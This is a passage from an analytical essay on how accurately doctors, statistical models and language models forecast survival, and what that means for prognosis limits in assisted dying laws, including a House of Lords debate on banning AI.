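Pinardi, Umidi and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary prognostic accuracy in severe frailty*, studied the patients whose survival doctors find hardest to predict. They followed 117 severely frail patients, with an average age of 86, who were admitted to a geriatric ward in Monza, Italy. Within three days of admission, a senior doctor, a trainee and a nurse each said whether they would be surprised if the patient died within one month and within three months. The researchers used the majority answer and report accuracy of 75.8% for survival of less than a month and 49.7% for survival of one to three months.

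Both percentages match the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients outside a category whom the staff correctly left out of it), not the share of forecasts that came true. Chance would give 50% on that scale. The staff placed 22 patients in the category of one to three months, and only two of them died in that time, a positive predictive value of 9%. This is another middle category, and a narrow one. For death at any point within three months, the paper's figures imply that 40 of the 68 patients whom the staff expected to die did so, or 59%, and that the staff foresaw 40 of the 47 deaths.

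Three professionals had just examined each patient, yet their forecasts had a positive predictive value of only 59% at three months, lower than the 70% that Australian oncologists reached at six months. Part of the reason is the wording, since the staff said only that they would not be surprised if the patient died. Delirium was also a problem, because about a third of the patients were acutely confused on admission, and their odds of an accurate forecast were less than half those of other patients. An infection or a new drug can cause delirium in a frail person, who may look close to death and then recover.

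Many people with advanced dementia would fail the mental capacity test in assisted dying laws whatever their prognosis, so the error rate for dementia, the worst in the London table, matters less to these laws than it might seem. People with heart or lung disease usually keep their capacity, and on the London figures a 12-month certificate would be wrong for them more than twice as often as for people with cancer.

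### Which way the errors run

Researchers have long thought that doctors overestimate how long dying patients will live, and the review by White and colleagues supports this on balance. In comparisons of median forecast with median survival, doctors overestimated in 13 and underestimated in five, with errors of up to about three months in either direction.

More recent studies are mixed. The oncologists in Korea and the ward staff in Monza were pessimistic. In Monza, 30% of patients lived longer than forecast and 9% died sooner. The Australian oncologists' estimates were too long about as often as they were too short. In Regensburg, 79% of the estimates were too long for patients who died within nine months, and 69% were too short for those who lived longer.

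The Regensburg pattern is weaker evidence about doctors' temperament than it seems. Suppose a doctor correctly estimates that a group of similar patients has a median survival of nine months and gives that figure for each of them. Half will die sooner and half later. If a researcher then groups the patients by how long they lived, every forecast will be too long for those who died within three months and too short for those who lived for two years, so the doctor will look optimistic about the first group and pessimistic about the second despite being unbiased. Many studies of doctors' optimism recruited people in hospices, most of whom died within weeks, so they would tend to show optimism even if doctors were unbiased.

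A legal limit sorts patients by their forecast survival, not their actual survival, so its accuracy depends on how long the patients forecast to fall on each side of it actually live. In London, compared with patients who outlived their forecast, those who died sooner than forecast were older and more often women with dementia, and more of them died in care homes. A time limit would tend to wrongly exclude these patients, though many of them would already have been ineligible for assisted dying because they lacked capacity.

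How long wrongly admitted people go on to live also matters, especially to supporters who, like Daniel Johnson in Scotland, mainly want to keep out people with years to live. Among the London cancer patients given "months", three quarters had died by day 239, or about eight months. Among people given the same forecast, a quarter of those with heart disease lived at least 639 days, and a quarter of those with dementia or frailty lived at least 670 days. A time limit that works roughly as its supporters intend for cancer would admit some people with other illnesses who have two years or more to live.

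Clinicians made large errors even at the shortest horizon. Of 192 people with respiratory disease whom they expected to die within days, 35 (18%) lived for more than a year or were still alive when follow-up ended. Among cancer patients the share was 2%. People with lung disease often have severe flare-ups on top of a slow decline, and Orlovic and colleagues think this makes it harder for doctors to tell when they are dying.

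## What "expected to die within six months" asks a forecaster to do

A doctor who gives a patient a 60% chance of dying within six months still has to decide whether that makes the death "expected". Lynn, Harrell and colleagues (1996), in *Defining the Terminally Ill*, pointed out that a statistical definition of terminal illness needs both a period and a probability, and that Medicare's hospice rules give only the period. One could read those rules as requiring a better than even chance of death within that period. In practice, hospices admitted people much closer to death, and only 15% of their Medicare patients lived six months or more.

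### What "expected" can mean

Scott Murray and Simon Etkind objected that doctors could take the Westminster bill's "can reasonably be expected" to mean more likely than not, or something looser, such as a realistic possibility. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *TIA Bill after Public Bill Committee stage* (2025) shows that the wording was still in the bill after committee. Some peers later tried to tighten it with amendments, listed in UK Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, that would have required death within six months to be "highly probable" or, in Baroness Lawlor's version, to have "an 80 per cent likelihood".

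Nahm and colleagues compared how the laws of Australia's states express the uncertainty in a survival forecast. Western Australia and New South Wales require that the illness will cause death within six months "on the balance of probabilities". Civil courts use that phrase to mean more likely than not, so a 51% chance would be enough. They thought Tasmania's wording, "expected to cause death within 6 months", seemed to require a stronger belief, perhaps 70%, 80% or 90%. Victoria and South Australia add the words "not exceeding 6 months", which a strict reader could take to mean that every approved patient should die within the limit. Nahm and colleagues doubted that any parliament intended this, and thought all the states meant that most approved patients would.

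A patient with a 60% chance of dying within six months would therefore qualify in New South Wales, while a doctor in Tasmania could reasonably refuse him on the same forecast.

### From a probability to a length of time

A simple model shows how much these readings differ. Suppose a patient's risk of dying is the same every day, however long she has already lived. Survival in a group of such patients then behaves like radioactive decay, a comparison that Stockler and colleagues recommend to oncologists. Half the group has died by the median survival time, half of the rest by twice that time, and so on. If *m* is the median, the chance of dying within a time *t* is

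1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

If patients have a median survival of three months, the number still alive halves twice in six months, leaving a quarter. Each patient's chance of dying within the six-month limit is therefore 75%. Rearranging the formula gives the longest median that passes each possible test.

| Reading of "expected within six months" | Chance of death required | Longest median that qualifies | Chance that a patient with that median is alive after a year |
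|---|---|---|---|
| A realistic possibility | 25% | 14.5 months | 56% |
| More likely than not | 50% | 6 months | 25% |
| Probable | 75% | 3 months | 6% |
| Baroness Lawlor's amendment | 80% | 2.6 months | 4% |
| Nearly certain | 90% | 1.8 months | 1% |

Going from the 50% test to the 90% test cuts the longest median survival that qualifies from six months to 1.8. A doctor would have to misjudge a patient's median by a factor of more than three to make as much difference. Some doctors do, but in Stockler and colleagues' study, patients with similar forecasts had an actual median survival close to the forecast.

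The number of months in a statute also means little without the required probability of death. A 12-month limit with a 75% test admits the same people as a six-month limit with a 50% test, because both require a median of six months or less. A Queensland doctor who wants to be fairly sure may approve the same patients as a New South Wales doctor who applies the balance of probabilities.

The required probability is a minimum, so the share of approved patients who die within the limit will be higher. If approved patients' median survival times were spread evenly between zero and six months, about 76% of those approved under a 50% test would die within the limit. Nahm and colleagues found a similar share, 70%, among cancer patients whose oncologists expected a median below six months, which is consistent with doctors applying a 50% test competently.

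### The Sydney proposal

Belinda Kiely, Martin Stockler and Sharon Nahm, cancer researchers at the University of Sydney, favour a strict reading. They start from a rule of thumb, based on their own studies of advanced cancer, that turns an oncologist's estimate of median survival into a range. Between 5% and 10% of patients die within a quarter of the estimated median, about half live between half and double the median, and 5% to 10% live more than three times as long. The researchers call three times the median the "best-case scenario".

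If "expected" means that about 90% of similar patients would die within the limit, then six months must be the best case and the median must be two months. In the University of Sydney's *Assessing life expectancy for voluntary assisted dying may prove challenging* (2022), Kiely gave this as the group's interpretation of most Australian laws and suggested that doctors could use its website, which calculates the three scenarios, when they assess eligibility. By the same reasoning, Queensland's 12-month limit would require a median of four months. The constant-risk formula gives a similar figure, an 87.5% chance of death within six months for a patient whose median is two.

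In a 2023 letter answering Nahm and colleagues, Christopher Ryan, Ben White and Cameron Stewart, a psychiatrist and two law professors, objected that the statutes did not support this reading. Courts give a statute its ordinary meaning, and the Victorian act mentions neither a percentage nor a best case, although parliament could have included either. On their reading, a doctor need only expect, on clinical grounds, that the illness will cause death within six months. They feared that the Sydney reading would shorten the limit from six months to two for some patients and exclude people whom parliament meant to include.

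Nahm and colleagues replied that they accepted the plain-English approach, but that a judgment about death within a given period is "inherently probabilistic". They wanted every state to adopt the same wording and to define how certain a doctor must be, and said they did not want to narrow the limit to two months.

The critics' reading of the existing statutes is more convincing. A person who says "I expect it to rain" does not usually mean that she is 90% sure, and a reading that excludes a man whose median survival is five months narrows the law, whether or not its proponents want that. But a doctor who follows the critics' advice still uses some cut-off, even if she never puts a figure on it, and neither her patient nor a reviewer can tell what it is. This supports the Sydney group's request to lawmakers, which does not depend on the group's two-month reading. Parliament could specify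 50%, which would settle the dispute in the critics' favour.

*Calculating Death* (Jacobowski 2011) makes a similar proposal for American hospice care, where doctors fear accusations of fraud if their patients live too long. It suggests requiring either an average survival of six months or a 50% probability of death within three months. The two tests would admit different people. If "average" means the median, the first requires a 50% chance of death within six months, while the second requires a 75% chance under the constant-risk model.

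### How much the cut-off changes in practice

Lynn and colleagues tried different cut-offs on patients from SUPPORT, a study that enrolled about 9,100 seriously ill people in five American hospitals between 1989 and 1994. Of these patients, 47% died within six months. A statistical model estimated each patient's probability of survival from their diagnosis, laboratory results and vital signs. The table shows how many patients would have counted as terminally ill under a 50% test and an 80% test.

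| Illness | Patients in the study | More than 50% chance of death within six months | More than 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1,387 | 125 | 25 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 967 | 164 | 39 |
| Lung cancer | 908 | 657 | 197 |
| Coma | 596 | 478 | 252 |

Across all eight illness groups, the stricter test cut the number of patients who qualified from 3,693 to 1,390. It excluded four fifths of the heart failure patients but only about half of those in a coma, so changing the required probability would also change the mix of illnesses among those who qualify.

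The stricter test tends to select people who cannot make the decision. Among patients with less than a 10% chance of living six months, 69% had an abnormal score on a scale of consciousness, compared with 28% of those whose chance was between 50% and 59%. SUPPORT patients were in hospital, often in intensive care, so these rates are far higher than would be expected among people who ask for assisted dying at home. The pattern probably holds more widely, since people close to death are often confused or sedated.

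Putting a probability in the statute would also help only if doctors' percentages were accurate. Lynn and colleagues compared the estimates of SUPPORT's doctors with what happened to their patients. Doctors gave 2,892 patients less than an even chance of living six months. Their average estimate for this group, calculated from the published figures, was 26%, and about 26% survived. The estimates were less accurate for the patients doctors thought least likely to survive. For the 1,884 patients given less than a 20% chance, the average estimate was about 8%, but 18% survived.

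Even so, an 80% test based on the doctors' estimates would have admitted a group of whom about 82% died within six months. Heart failure was the exception. Doctors gave 79 heart failure patients an average 6% chance of surviving six months, but 43% survived that long.

### Why the middle is hardest

Suppose the doctor makes no mistakes about probabilities. She sees many patients whose median survival is 146 days, which is the median Orlovic and colleagues found for people in London given a prognosis of "months". She also knows that their risk of dying is constant over time. For each time horizon, she predicts death or survival, whichever is more likely.

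| Horizon | Chance of death within it | Her answer to "Will this patient die within it?" | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 6% | No | 94% |
| Three months | 35% | No | 65% |
| 146 days | 50% | Either | 50% |
| Six months | 58% | Yes | 58% |
| One year | 82% | Yes | 82% |
| Two years | 97% | Yes | 97% |

Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated in every row, but under a six-month limit with a 50% test she would still wrongly admit 42 of every 100 such patients. If the law required 75% instead, she would refuse all 100, including the 58 who would die within six months. She can't avoid either error with the skill she has.

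A yes-or-no forecast of whether a patient will die within a given horizon is hardest when the horizon equals the patient's median survival. The hardest horizon is ten days for someone with a median of ten days, for whom a six-month forecast is easy, and three years for someone with a median of three years. The yes-or-no answer that a prognosis limit requires therefore becomes less certain as the horizon approaches the median and more certain beyond it. HAS told the French government that uncertainty grows with the horizon, which is true of the date of death but not of yes-or-no forecasts past the median.

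Any limit, not just six months, will be hard to apply to patients whose median survival is close to it, and under a 50% test these are the patients on the border of eligibility. Moving the limit to 12 months makes the decision easier for people with a median of five months and harder for people with a median of a year.

### Where the constant risk fails

Real death rates change over time. Stockler and colleagues found that a formula that assumes a constant risk of death fitted the survival of their 102 cancer patients well, but they called the fit fortuitous and had not tried any other formula. They explained that deaths bunch around the median in a group of very similar patients, while in a mixed group the frailest die early and the others live longer than the formula implies.

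The Sydney and London figures depart from the formula in opposite directions. Of the Sydney patients, 61% lived between half and double their forecast, compared with 46% under the formula. In the London "months" group, 63% died within a year, compared with 82% under the formula, probably because "months" covered people with very different outlooks.

New treatments can also make the multiples inaccurate. *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* tested the Sydney rule on drug trials and reports that a quarter of the median survival gave an accurate worst case in four of five groups on targeted drugs but in none of the ten on immunotherapy.

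Two patients with the same chance of dying within six months may also differ greatly in what happens afterwards. Lynn and colleagues compared a group of coma patients with a group of lung cancer patients, each with 20% survival at six months. Nearly all the deaths in the coma group came early, and most patients who reached six months went on living. The lung cancer patients kept dying, and almost none were alive after two years. A wrongly admitted coma patient would therefore lose far more time than a wrongly admitted lung cancer patient, a difference the six-month percentage doesn't show.

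These failures make the medians in the first table approximate, especially outside cancer. They do not affect the choice between a 50% test and a 90% test, because a doctor can apply either test to any forecast expressed as a probability.

### Errors that information can and cannot remove

The doctor who was right only 58% of the time had patients who were all alike. Real patients differ, so a forecaster who can tell them apart can be more accurate. Imagine a clinic where half the patients have a median survival of two months and half a median of 18, and where everyone within each half has the same risk of death, constant over time. Overall, 54% will die within six months. A doctor who cannot tell the two groups apart does best by predicting that everyone will die within six months, which is right 54% of the time. If she can tell them apart, she can predict death within six months only for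 the first group and be right 83% of the time.

Better information raises accuracy from 54% to 83%, whether it comes from a scan, a blood test or longer acquaintance with the patient. The remaining 17% of forecasts are wrong because, even within each half, some people die sooner than others for reasons that nobody can yet see. The Korean oncologists in *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* were right 72% to 83% of the time about whether patients would be alive at points between 12 and 48 weeks, which suggests that they were good at telling which patients would die sooner.

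They did much worse at estimating how long each patient would live, with only 33.5% of their estimates accurate. Much of that shortfall is probably unavoidable. If the risk of death stays constant over time, a doctor who knows a patient's median survival exactly and gives it as her estimate will come within a third of the actual survival time only 24% of the time. The best possible single estimate would do so 25% of the time. Stockler's oncologists achieved 29% and the German doctors in Regensburg about 26%, slightly better than constant risk allows, because real deaths can bunch around the median. A doctor with perfect knowledge of the risks might score about the same as these doctors, though critics often cite such scores as proof that doctors forecast badly.

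*Prediction in Survival Analysis*, by Henderson and Jones, compared experienced physicians' forecasts for lung cancer patients with those of proportional hazards models, in which each patient's characteristics raise or lower a shared underlying death rate. Neither was very accurate. The paper also showed that the assumptions behind such a model allow it to explain only a fairly small part of the variation in survival. *Accuracy of point predictions in survival analysis* (Henderson, Jones and Stare, 2001) found that the standard models inherently predict poorly when given realistic values.

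Henderson and Keiding (2005), in *Individual survival time prediction using statistical models*, responded to people who wanted doctors to guess less and rely more on statistical scores. They argued that scores can be useful for groups, but that survival is too uncertain for even the best analysis to give a useful single-number prediction for one patient. This is a strong argument against telling a patient that she has five months, but a weaker one against a six-month certificate. The certificate requires only a judgment about whether she will probably die within six months, and a forecaster with varied patients can do considerably better than chance at that.

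The remaining error depends on what doctors can measure. In Stockler's study, more than half of the variation in survival was unexplained, and the researchers could not say how much of it better tests might account for. Evidence from heart failure suggests that some error will remain even with better tests. On the day before death, the model still gave the typical SUPPORT patient with heart failure a better than even chance of living two more months. Many such patients die of a sudden disturbance of the heart's rhythm, which Lynn and colleagues compare to a lightning strike, so a doctor can know that the risk is high without knowing when the patient will die.

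More data and stronger algorithms do not always help. *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, an article in the population research magazine N-IUSSP, describes a combination of seven machine-learning algorithms that explained 1.3% of the variation in age at death among people outside its training data. Group averages still differed, with better-educated men at 65 living nearly three years longer than less-educated men. The algorithms were tested on the general population, however, and a doctor with a dying patient's scans has far more information.

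How long a patient has already survived can also improve the forecast. If every patient had the same constant risk, a woman who had survived three months would have the same outlook as at the start, and a doctor could reasonably certify her again and again. In the mixed clinic, 72% of the patients still alive after three months belong to the group with the 18-month median, and the chance that a survivor will die within the next six months has fallen from 54% to 40%. The regular reviews that Sam Ahmedzai proposed would therefore catch some mistakes even if the doctors learned nothing new except that the patient was still alive.

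## Whether machine-learning models forecast better

Hospital records hold thousands of facts that might help doctors tell patients with two months to live from patients with 18. A machine-learning model combines such facts into an estimate of each patient's risk of death. Some hospitals already use these models, mostly to prompt staff to talk with patients about the end of life. No model can remove the errors that come from chance, but one might forecast better than a doctor by using more information or using it more consistently.

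The best recent models seem to rank patients about as well as good oncologists do. There is much less evidence that the models' six-month probabilities of death are accurate for patients with a roughly even chance of dying by then. These patients are the hardest to judge under a prognosis limit.

### From medical records to a yes or no

To build a survival model, researchers choose a starting date for each past patient, such as a clinic visit, collect what the records held by then, and find out whether and when the patient died. Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, describe a model that Stanford's cancer doctors have used since 2020. Its builders used the records of 15,410 people with metastatic cancer and set aside a fifth of them to test the finished model. The model's 4,279 inputs include phrases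 from doctors' notes and scan reports, blood results, pulse, blood pressure, and diagnosis and procedure codes. Recent information counts for more than old.

The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions fit the recorded deaths as closely as possible, with a penalty that reduces how much the model picks up patterns found only in these patients.

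A simple model turns the weighted sum into one probability for a fixed period, such as the chance of dying within a year, so it cannot give a figure for six months. The Stanford model produces a whole survival curve instead. It divides five years into 12 intervals and estimates, for each, the chance that a patient alive at the start will be alive at the end. Multiplying these chances gives the chance of surviving to any later point. A patient with a 90% chance of surviving the first interval and then an 80% chance of surviving the second has a 72% chance of surviving both.

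A model that predicts a survival curve could serve both a six-month law and a 12-month law. However, the Stanford model's curve depends on a single weighted sum, so two patients with the same sum get the same curve. This is true even if one faces a crisis that will either kill her or pass and the other faces a steady decline.

Some patients are still alive when the hospital loses touch with them or the study ends, and model builders have to decide how to count them. Suppose 100 patients start, 20 die within three months, and another 20 then move away. Of the 60 who remain, 15 die in the next three months. Leaving out the people who moved gives a six-month death rate of 35 in 80, or 44%. Counting them as survivors gives 35%. A survival model uses them only for the three months in which their outcome is known. Survival was 80% in the first three months and 75% among those who remained in the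 next three, which gives 60% survival over six months and a death rate of 40%.

The 40% figure is accurate only if the people who moved had the same outlook as those who stayed. Gensheimer and colleagues warn that sicker patients are more likely to drop out of a hospital's records, which makes survival look longer than it was.

The last step is to choose a cut-off that turns the probability into a yes or no. A law that required death within its time limit to be more likely than not would need a cut-off of 50%. A hospital that wants to prompt conversations can set a much lower cut-off, because an unnecessary conversation does little harm.

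### A vendor's index and a hospital's own model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software to hospitals, offers an End of Life Care Index that scores adults from 0 to 100 on their risk of dying within a year. It uses age, blood results, illnesses and medicines, but not cancer stage, which hospital records rarely hold in a form the software can read. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.86 for cancer patients. Gensheimer and colleagues tested the index and the Stanford model on the same 1,399 outpatients with metastatic cancer, seen in 2021 and 2022.

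| | Epic's index | Stanford's model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at 180 days (1,342 patients) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| AUROC at one year (1,283 patients) | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Patients flagged as high risk | 484 | 484 |
| Sensitivity at one year | 63% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value at one year | 38% | 46% (published as 65%) |

The published 65% cannot be right, because it would mean that 315 of the 484 flagged patients died within a year, and only 297 of all the patients did. The paper's reported sensitivity and specificity imply about 46%.

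Epic's index did worse than the company had reported, probably in part because metastatic cancer patients are all at fairly high risk and therefore harder to rank. Epic developed the index on a population in which about 1.5% of people died within a year. People with high scores in that population had a 25% chance of dying, roughly 17 times the average. Among the Stanford patients, 23% died within a year, and those with high scores had only a 38% chance of dying.

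The Stanford model's AUROC of 0.85 at 180 days is slightly higher than the 0.82 that the Korean oncologists reached at six months, but the difference in patients favours the model. The Korean study left out people whom doctors expected to live more than a year, while 78% of the Stanford patients survived that long.

No one had to show that either score's percentages were right. Epic tells customers that its index is not a calibrated probability. Gensheimer and colleagues did not report calibration for the Stanford model. They note that if records omit some deaths, even a well-calibrated model will seem to predict too many.

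The Stanford model's AUROC, which measures how well its scores ranked patients, was 0.85 for patients aged 60 or younger and 0.82 for those over 72. The Epic index's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.70 between the same groups. Only 32 of the patients were Black, too few for a useful estimate. An equal AUROC in two groups would not make a model fair to both, because it could rank patients well within each group and still overstate the risk of death for everyone in one of them. Members of that group would then qualify too easily under a prognosis limit.

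The Stanford predictions also show how few outpatients would qualify under a strict law. The patient at greatest risk had about an 87% predicted chance of dying within a year, or about 63% within six months if the risk were constant over time. On that assumption, none of the 1,399 patients would have met Baroness Lawlor's proposed 80% test, though all of them had metastatic cancer. Only those with a one-year risk of at least 75% would have met a 50% test at six months.

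### Calibration, outside tests and drift

*Validation of the prognostic model “oncologiq palliative” for head and neck cancer* (2025) comes closest to testing the accuracy that a six-month law needs. The researchers compared predicted with actual survival at six months and one year, in more recent patients and in patients at a different hospital. For the recent patients, the predictions were close to correct at both times. At the other hospital, the model overestimated six-month survival and underestimated one-year survival. If the paper measures the errors on the usual scale, patients there who were given a 50% chance of surviving six months had an actual chance of about 45%, and those given a 50% chance of surviving a year had an actual chance of about 58%.

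These errors are modest, although they fall around the line where a 50% test divides people. The model was weaker at ranking patients. Its AUROC-style score among the recent patients was 0.66 at six months, so its percentages did little to separate those who would die soon from those who would not. The Stanford model ranks patients much better, but this comparison includes no published evidence that its percentages are accurate. A law that relied on a model would need one that ranks patients well and gives accurate percentages.

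Most models have not had even this much testing. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* (2026) found 77 models that predict death within a year or less in adults with advanced cancer, and researchers had tested only 35 of them on outside patients. Testing described as external can also use patients from the same centre. *Development and validation of simplified prognostic models for 14- and 30-day mortality* (Huang and Yang, 2026) describes 748 of its patients as an external validation group, although it was a single-centre study.

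Gensheimer and colleagues say their model would not work well at another hospital because it relies on Stanford's custom procedure codes. This would be a serious problem for a national law. Either each hospital would use its own model, and the same patient might qualify in one city but not another, or all would share a simpler model that ranked patients less well.

Models can also go out of date as treatment improves. The Stanford model was trained on patients treated between 2008 and 2020. It ranked the 2021–2022 patients almost as well, with a score of 0.77 compared with 0.78 in the original test. But a model can still rank patients well after its percentages have become wrong. Suppose a new drug lengthens every patient's median survival by half. The order in which patients are likely to die stays the same, and so does the AUROC. A patient whose median was six months now has a median of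 nine, and her chance of dying within six months, on the constant-risk formula, has fallen from 50% to 37%, but a model trained before the drug arrived would still give her 50%.

Doctors face the same problem, but they may notice that patients on a new drug are living longer before the records show it. A rule of thumb that worked for older melanoma treatments has already failed with immunotherapy.

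Few studies compare machine-learning models directly with clinicians. In 2021 an earlier version of the Stanford model predicted one-year mortality about as well as the patients' own doctors. A later study of 150 hospitalized cancer patients compared Epic's index with an oncologist's answer to the one-year surprise question. The index flagged only 28% of the patients whose death would not have surprised the oncologist, though 88% of the patients it flagged were in that group. Gensheimer and colleagues conclude that the index underestimated these patients' risk. They may be right, but the study did not check which patients died, and many patients whose death would not surprise a doctor survive the year.

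### Language models

General-purpose language models can forecast survival without special training, which makes them tempting for a doctor who has a patient's notes but no suitable model. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) turned the records of patients with five kinds of cancer into short written descriptions and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol how long each patient would survive. They compared its forecasts with those of a random survival forest, a conventional model they trained on patients with the same cancer from the same source.

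GPT-5.6-Sol came close to the trained models on average error. For lung cancer in one of the two patient groups, its estimates were off by an average of 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the trained model. Average error in years is a poor guide to accuracy at a six-month limit, though the language model's average survival curves were most accurate in the early years. It ranked patients less accurately than the trained models for every cancer in both groups. It also failed a calibration test for most of the cancers. The trained models passed for all five cancers in one group but only one in the other.

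When the researchers asked GPT-5.6-Sol the same questions three times, a patient's predicted survival typically varied by 0.23 years, or about 12 weeks. They call this variation small, and it is compared with a ten-year prediction. It would matter a great deal to someone close to a six-month limit, although forecasts for patients with so little time left probably vary less.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, tested forecasts over a period much closer to the legal one. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the hospital discharge summaries of patients with any of 11 kinds of cancer and asked it whether each patient would die within 90 days. An earlier study had reported better predictions when a model first saw the notes and outcomes of similar patients. Zhan and colleagues repeated that method with added controls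 on 5,666 records. About 16% of the patients died.

| How the researchers used the model | AUROC | Predicted to die | Correct forecasts | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording of the question | 0.83 | 69% | 47% | 23% | 98% |
| Different wording | 0.86 | 36% | 75% | 38% | 83% |
| With five similar patients shown first | 0.82 | 18% | 83% | 48% | 53% |
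| Different wording, with the cut-off adjusted | 0.86 | 9% | 87% | 66% | 36% |

The figures are averages over the 11 cancers, and the last two columns are calculated from the published columns. A forecast that nobody would die would have been correct 84% of the time, more often than every version except the last.

All four versions ranked patients about equally well but gave very different predictions of how many would die. Showing the model example patients did not improve its ranking but made it predict death less often, and its predictions of death rose and fell with the number of deaths among the examples. Five patients chosen at random had almost the same effect as five similar ones. With a stronger method of finding similar patients, the model ranked better than it did with random examples, but still worse than with the patient's notes alone.

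If a law used such a model to decide eligibility, whoever wrote the question would set the legal test. The original wording would have admitted nearly everyone who was dying, along with more than three times as many people who were not. The adjusted cut-off would have admitted far fewer survivors but excluded nearly two thirds of the people who died. The adjusted cut-off also had the highest share of correct forecasts, so a health ministry that chose a model by its accuracy would pick the one that excluded the largest number of dying patients.

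The same model, given no examples, ranked patients about as well as conventional text classifiers trained on hundreds of cases for each cancer. A larger version reached 0.87. Stronger language models released since both studies may do better, but ranking was not the main problem in Zhan and colleagues' results.

### When a prompt becomes a test of eligibility

Several of these tools were made to prompt conversations with patients about their wishes for future care. Epic's index helps staff decide which patients to approach, and the Stanford model has increased the number of these conversations. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool*, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians in New York about ALERT, which predicts death within six months in people with advanced cancer so that staff can improve their end-of-life care. Many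 assisted dying laws use the same six-month period, so ALERT might look suitable for deciding eligibility, though it was not designed for that.

These cut-offs would be wrong for deciding eligibility. Epic set its high-risk threshold so that 25% of the people above it would die within a year. That is reasonable for prompting a conversation, since the other three quarters lose a little time and perhaps some peace of mind. If the law used the same threshold, most of the people who qualified would have more than a year to live. Gensheimer and colleagues set the Stanford model's threshold at a predicted one-year risk of death above 31%, only because that flagged the same number of patients as Epic's. In practice a clinic chooses its threshold partly by how many conversations its staff can manage, so hiring another nurse might lower it. Staffing should not affect who may have a lethal drug.

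Past care also affects the forecasts. One of the Stanford model's inputs is the billing code for a conversation about advance care planning, and for 406 of the 1,399 patients it was among the five inputs that most shortened predicted survival. Doctors tend to have these conversations with patients who are already very ill, so the code helps prediction in ordinary practice. But almost everyone who asks for an assisted death will have talked to a doctor about the end of life, so the code would no longer separate sicker applicants from healthier ones, and it would shorten the forecasts for both. A record of palliative care and a prescription for morphine also shortened predicted survival.

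The deaths in the records also reflect past care. If hospitals once treated a group of patients less actively and more of them died early as a result, a model trained on their records would forecast early death for similar patients today, even if better treatment is now available. Where assisted dying is legal, some of the recorded deaths within six months will be assisted ones. Without correction, each of these would count in training as evidence that a forecast of death within six months was right.

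A model could still help as an independent check on the two doctors if its mistakes differed from theirs. But if both doctors see the same score before deciding and usually follow it, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second opinion will protect patients less, even if neither doctor has seen the other's notes. A more cautious arrangement would have each doctor record a forecast before seeing the model's. A disagreement could then lead to a further assessment, but the score alone would never be enough to admit or refuse anyone.

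### The House of Lords debate on banning AI

The Westminster assisted dying bill placed no limits on artificial intelligence. On 30 January 2026 the House of Lords debated Amendment 66, which would have barred the use of AI "to carry out any functions" under the bill. UK Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Eighth Marshalled List of Amendments* gives the amendment's text and lists its four backers, led by Baroness Coffey, a former Conservative minister.

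Coffey admitted that the amendment was blunt and said she had tabled it to start a debate. She feared that assisted dying would become routine and that officials would hand parts of the process to machines. She described asking ChatGPT about her career and getting the false answer that she had become a director of a financial regulator. She also asked how much confidence the government had in AI forecasts of how long people would live.

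Baroness O'Loan, who also signed the amendment, made a stronger argument about forecasting. According to Parallel Parliament, she warned that a model trained on biased data could label some groups as terminally ill more often than others and subtly affect which options they heard about, including assisted dying. A good overall AUROC can hide this failure. She added that a law passed in 2025 requires meaningful human involvement in significant automated decisions, and that after an assisted death the records might be the only evidence of what happened in the consulting room.

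The Bishop of Hereford, Richard Jackson, thought a total ban would deprive patients of useful tools, since AI already reads scans and X-rays, often as well as clinicians do. He wanted to keep such tools but exclude any future general-purpose AI from the decision, which he said required "intelligence, wisdom, and love". Church Times' *Lords debate use of AI to medically assess terminally ill patients* (2026) reported the same distinction. The distinction works for software that reads X-rays but less well for survival forecasts, because Zhan and colleagues got theirs from a general-purpose language model that anyone can download, and it ranked patients about as well as classifiers built for the job. For these laws, the kind of system that made a forecast matters less than whether anyone has checked its percentages and how much the doctor relies on them.

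Others objected that a ban on AI could not work. Baroness Gerada, a GP, pointed out that surgeries' telephone, patient record and prescribing systems already use AI, so under a ban a patient seeking an assisted death could hardly use any of them (Westminster Brief). Baroness Merron, the health minister, said the amendment could make the bill unworkable. As AI spread through the health service, she said, staff might be unable to separate out the systems used for assisted dying, and patients could end up with a less safe parallel service. These are good arguments against banning AI from all functions, but they do not rule out a narrower ban on using a survival score to decide eligibility.

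Lord Wolfson, a Conservative barrister who described his own approach as exploratory, worried that AI tends to spread gradually, without anyone consciously choosing it. If a hospital's software already showed a mortality score beside every cancer patient's name, doctors assessing an applicant would see it whether or not Parliament had thought about it. In this way, a score meant to prompt conversations could become an eligibility test.

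Later that day, on a different amendment, Wolfson argued that a person can have a "reasonable expectation" of something that is less likely than not, such as rain when the chance is 30%. On that reading, a patient with a 30% chance of dying within six months could qualify. Baroness Lawlor had proposed the 80% test, to be certified in writing by two consultants. She also doubted that AI suited individual cases, because it learns from large sets of data. But a doctor's forecast also rests on earlier patients. An 80% test would give doctors more reason to consult a model, since models give percentages that researchers can check against deaths. Wolfson and Lawlor disagreed about how likely death must be, and a better model would not have settled that.

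Lord Stevens, a former head of the health service in England, agreed that bias and invented facts were real risks, but he thought the amendment was too broad because machine learning would probably inform the prognosis that doctors had to discuss with patients. He also warned peers not to treat human judgment as the gold standard. According to Parallel Parliament's *Debates between Lord Markham and Lord Stevens of Birmingham* (2026), he cited the 32% figure from the London study, which does not measure accuracy at six months. His general point holds without that figure, because a model should be compared with the doctors it would assist, who are also often wrong.

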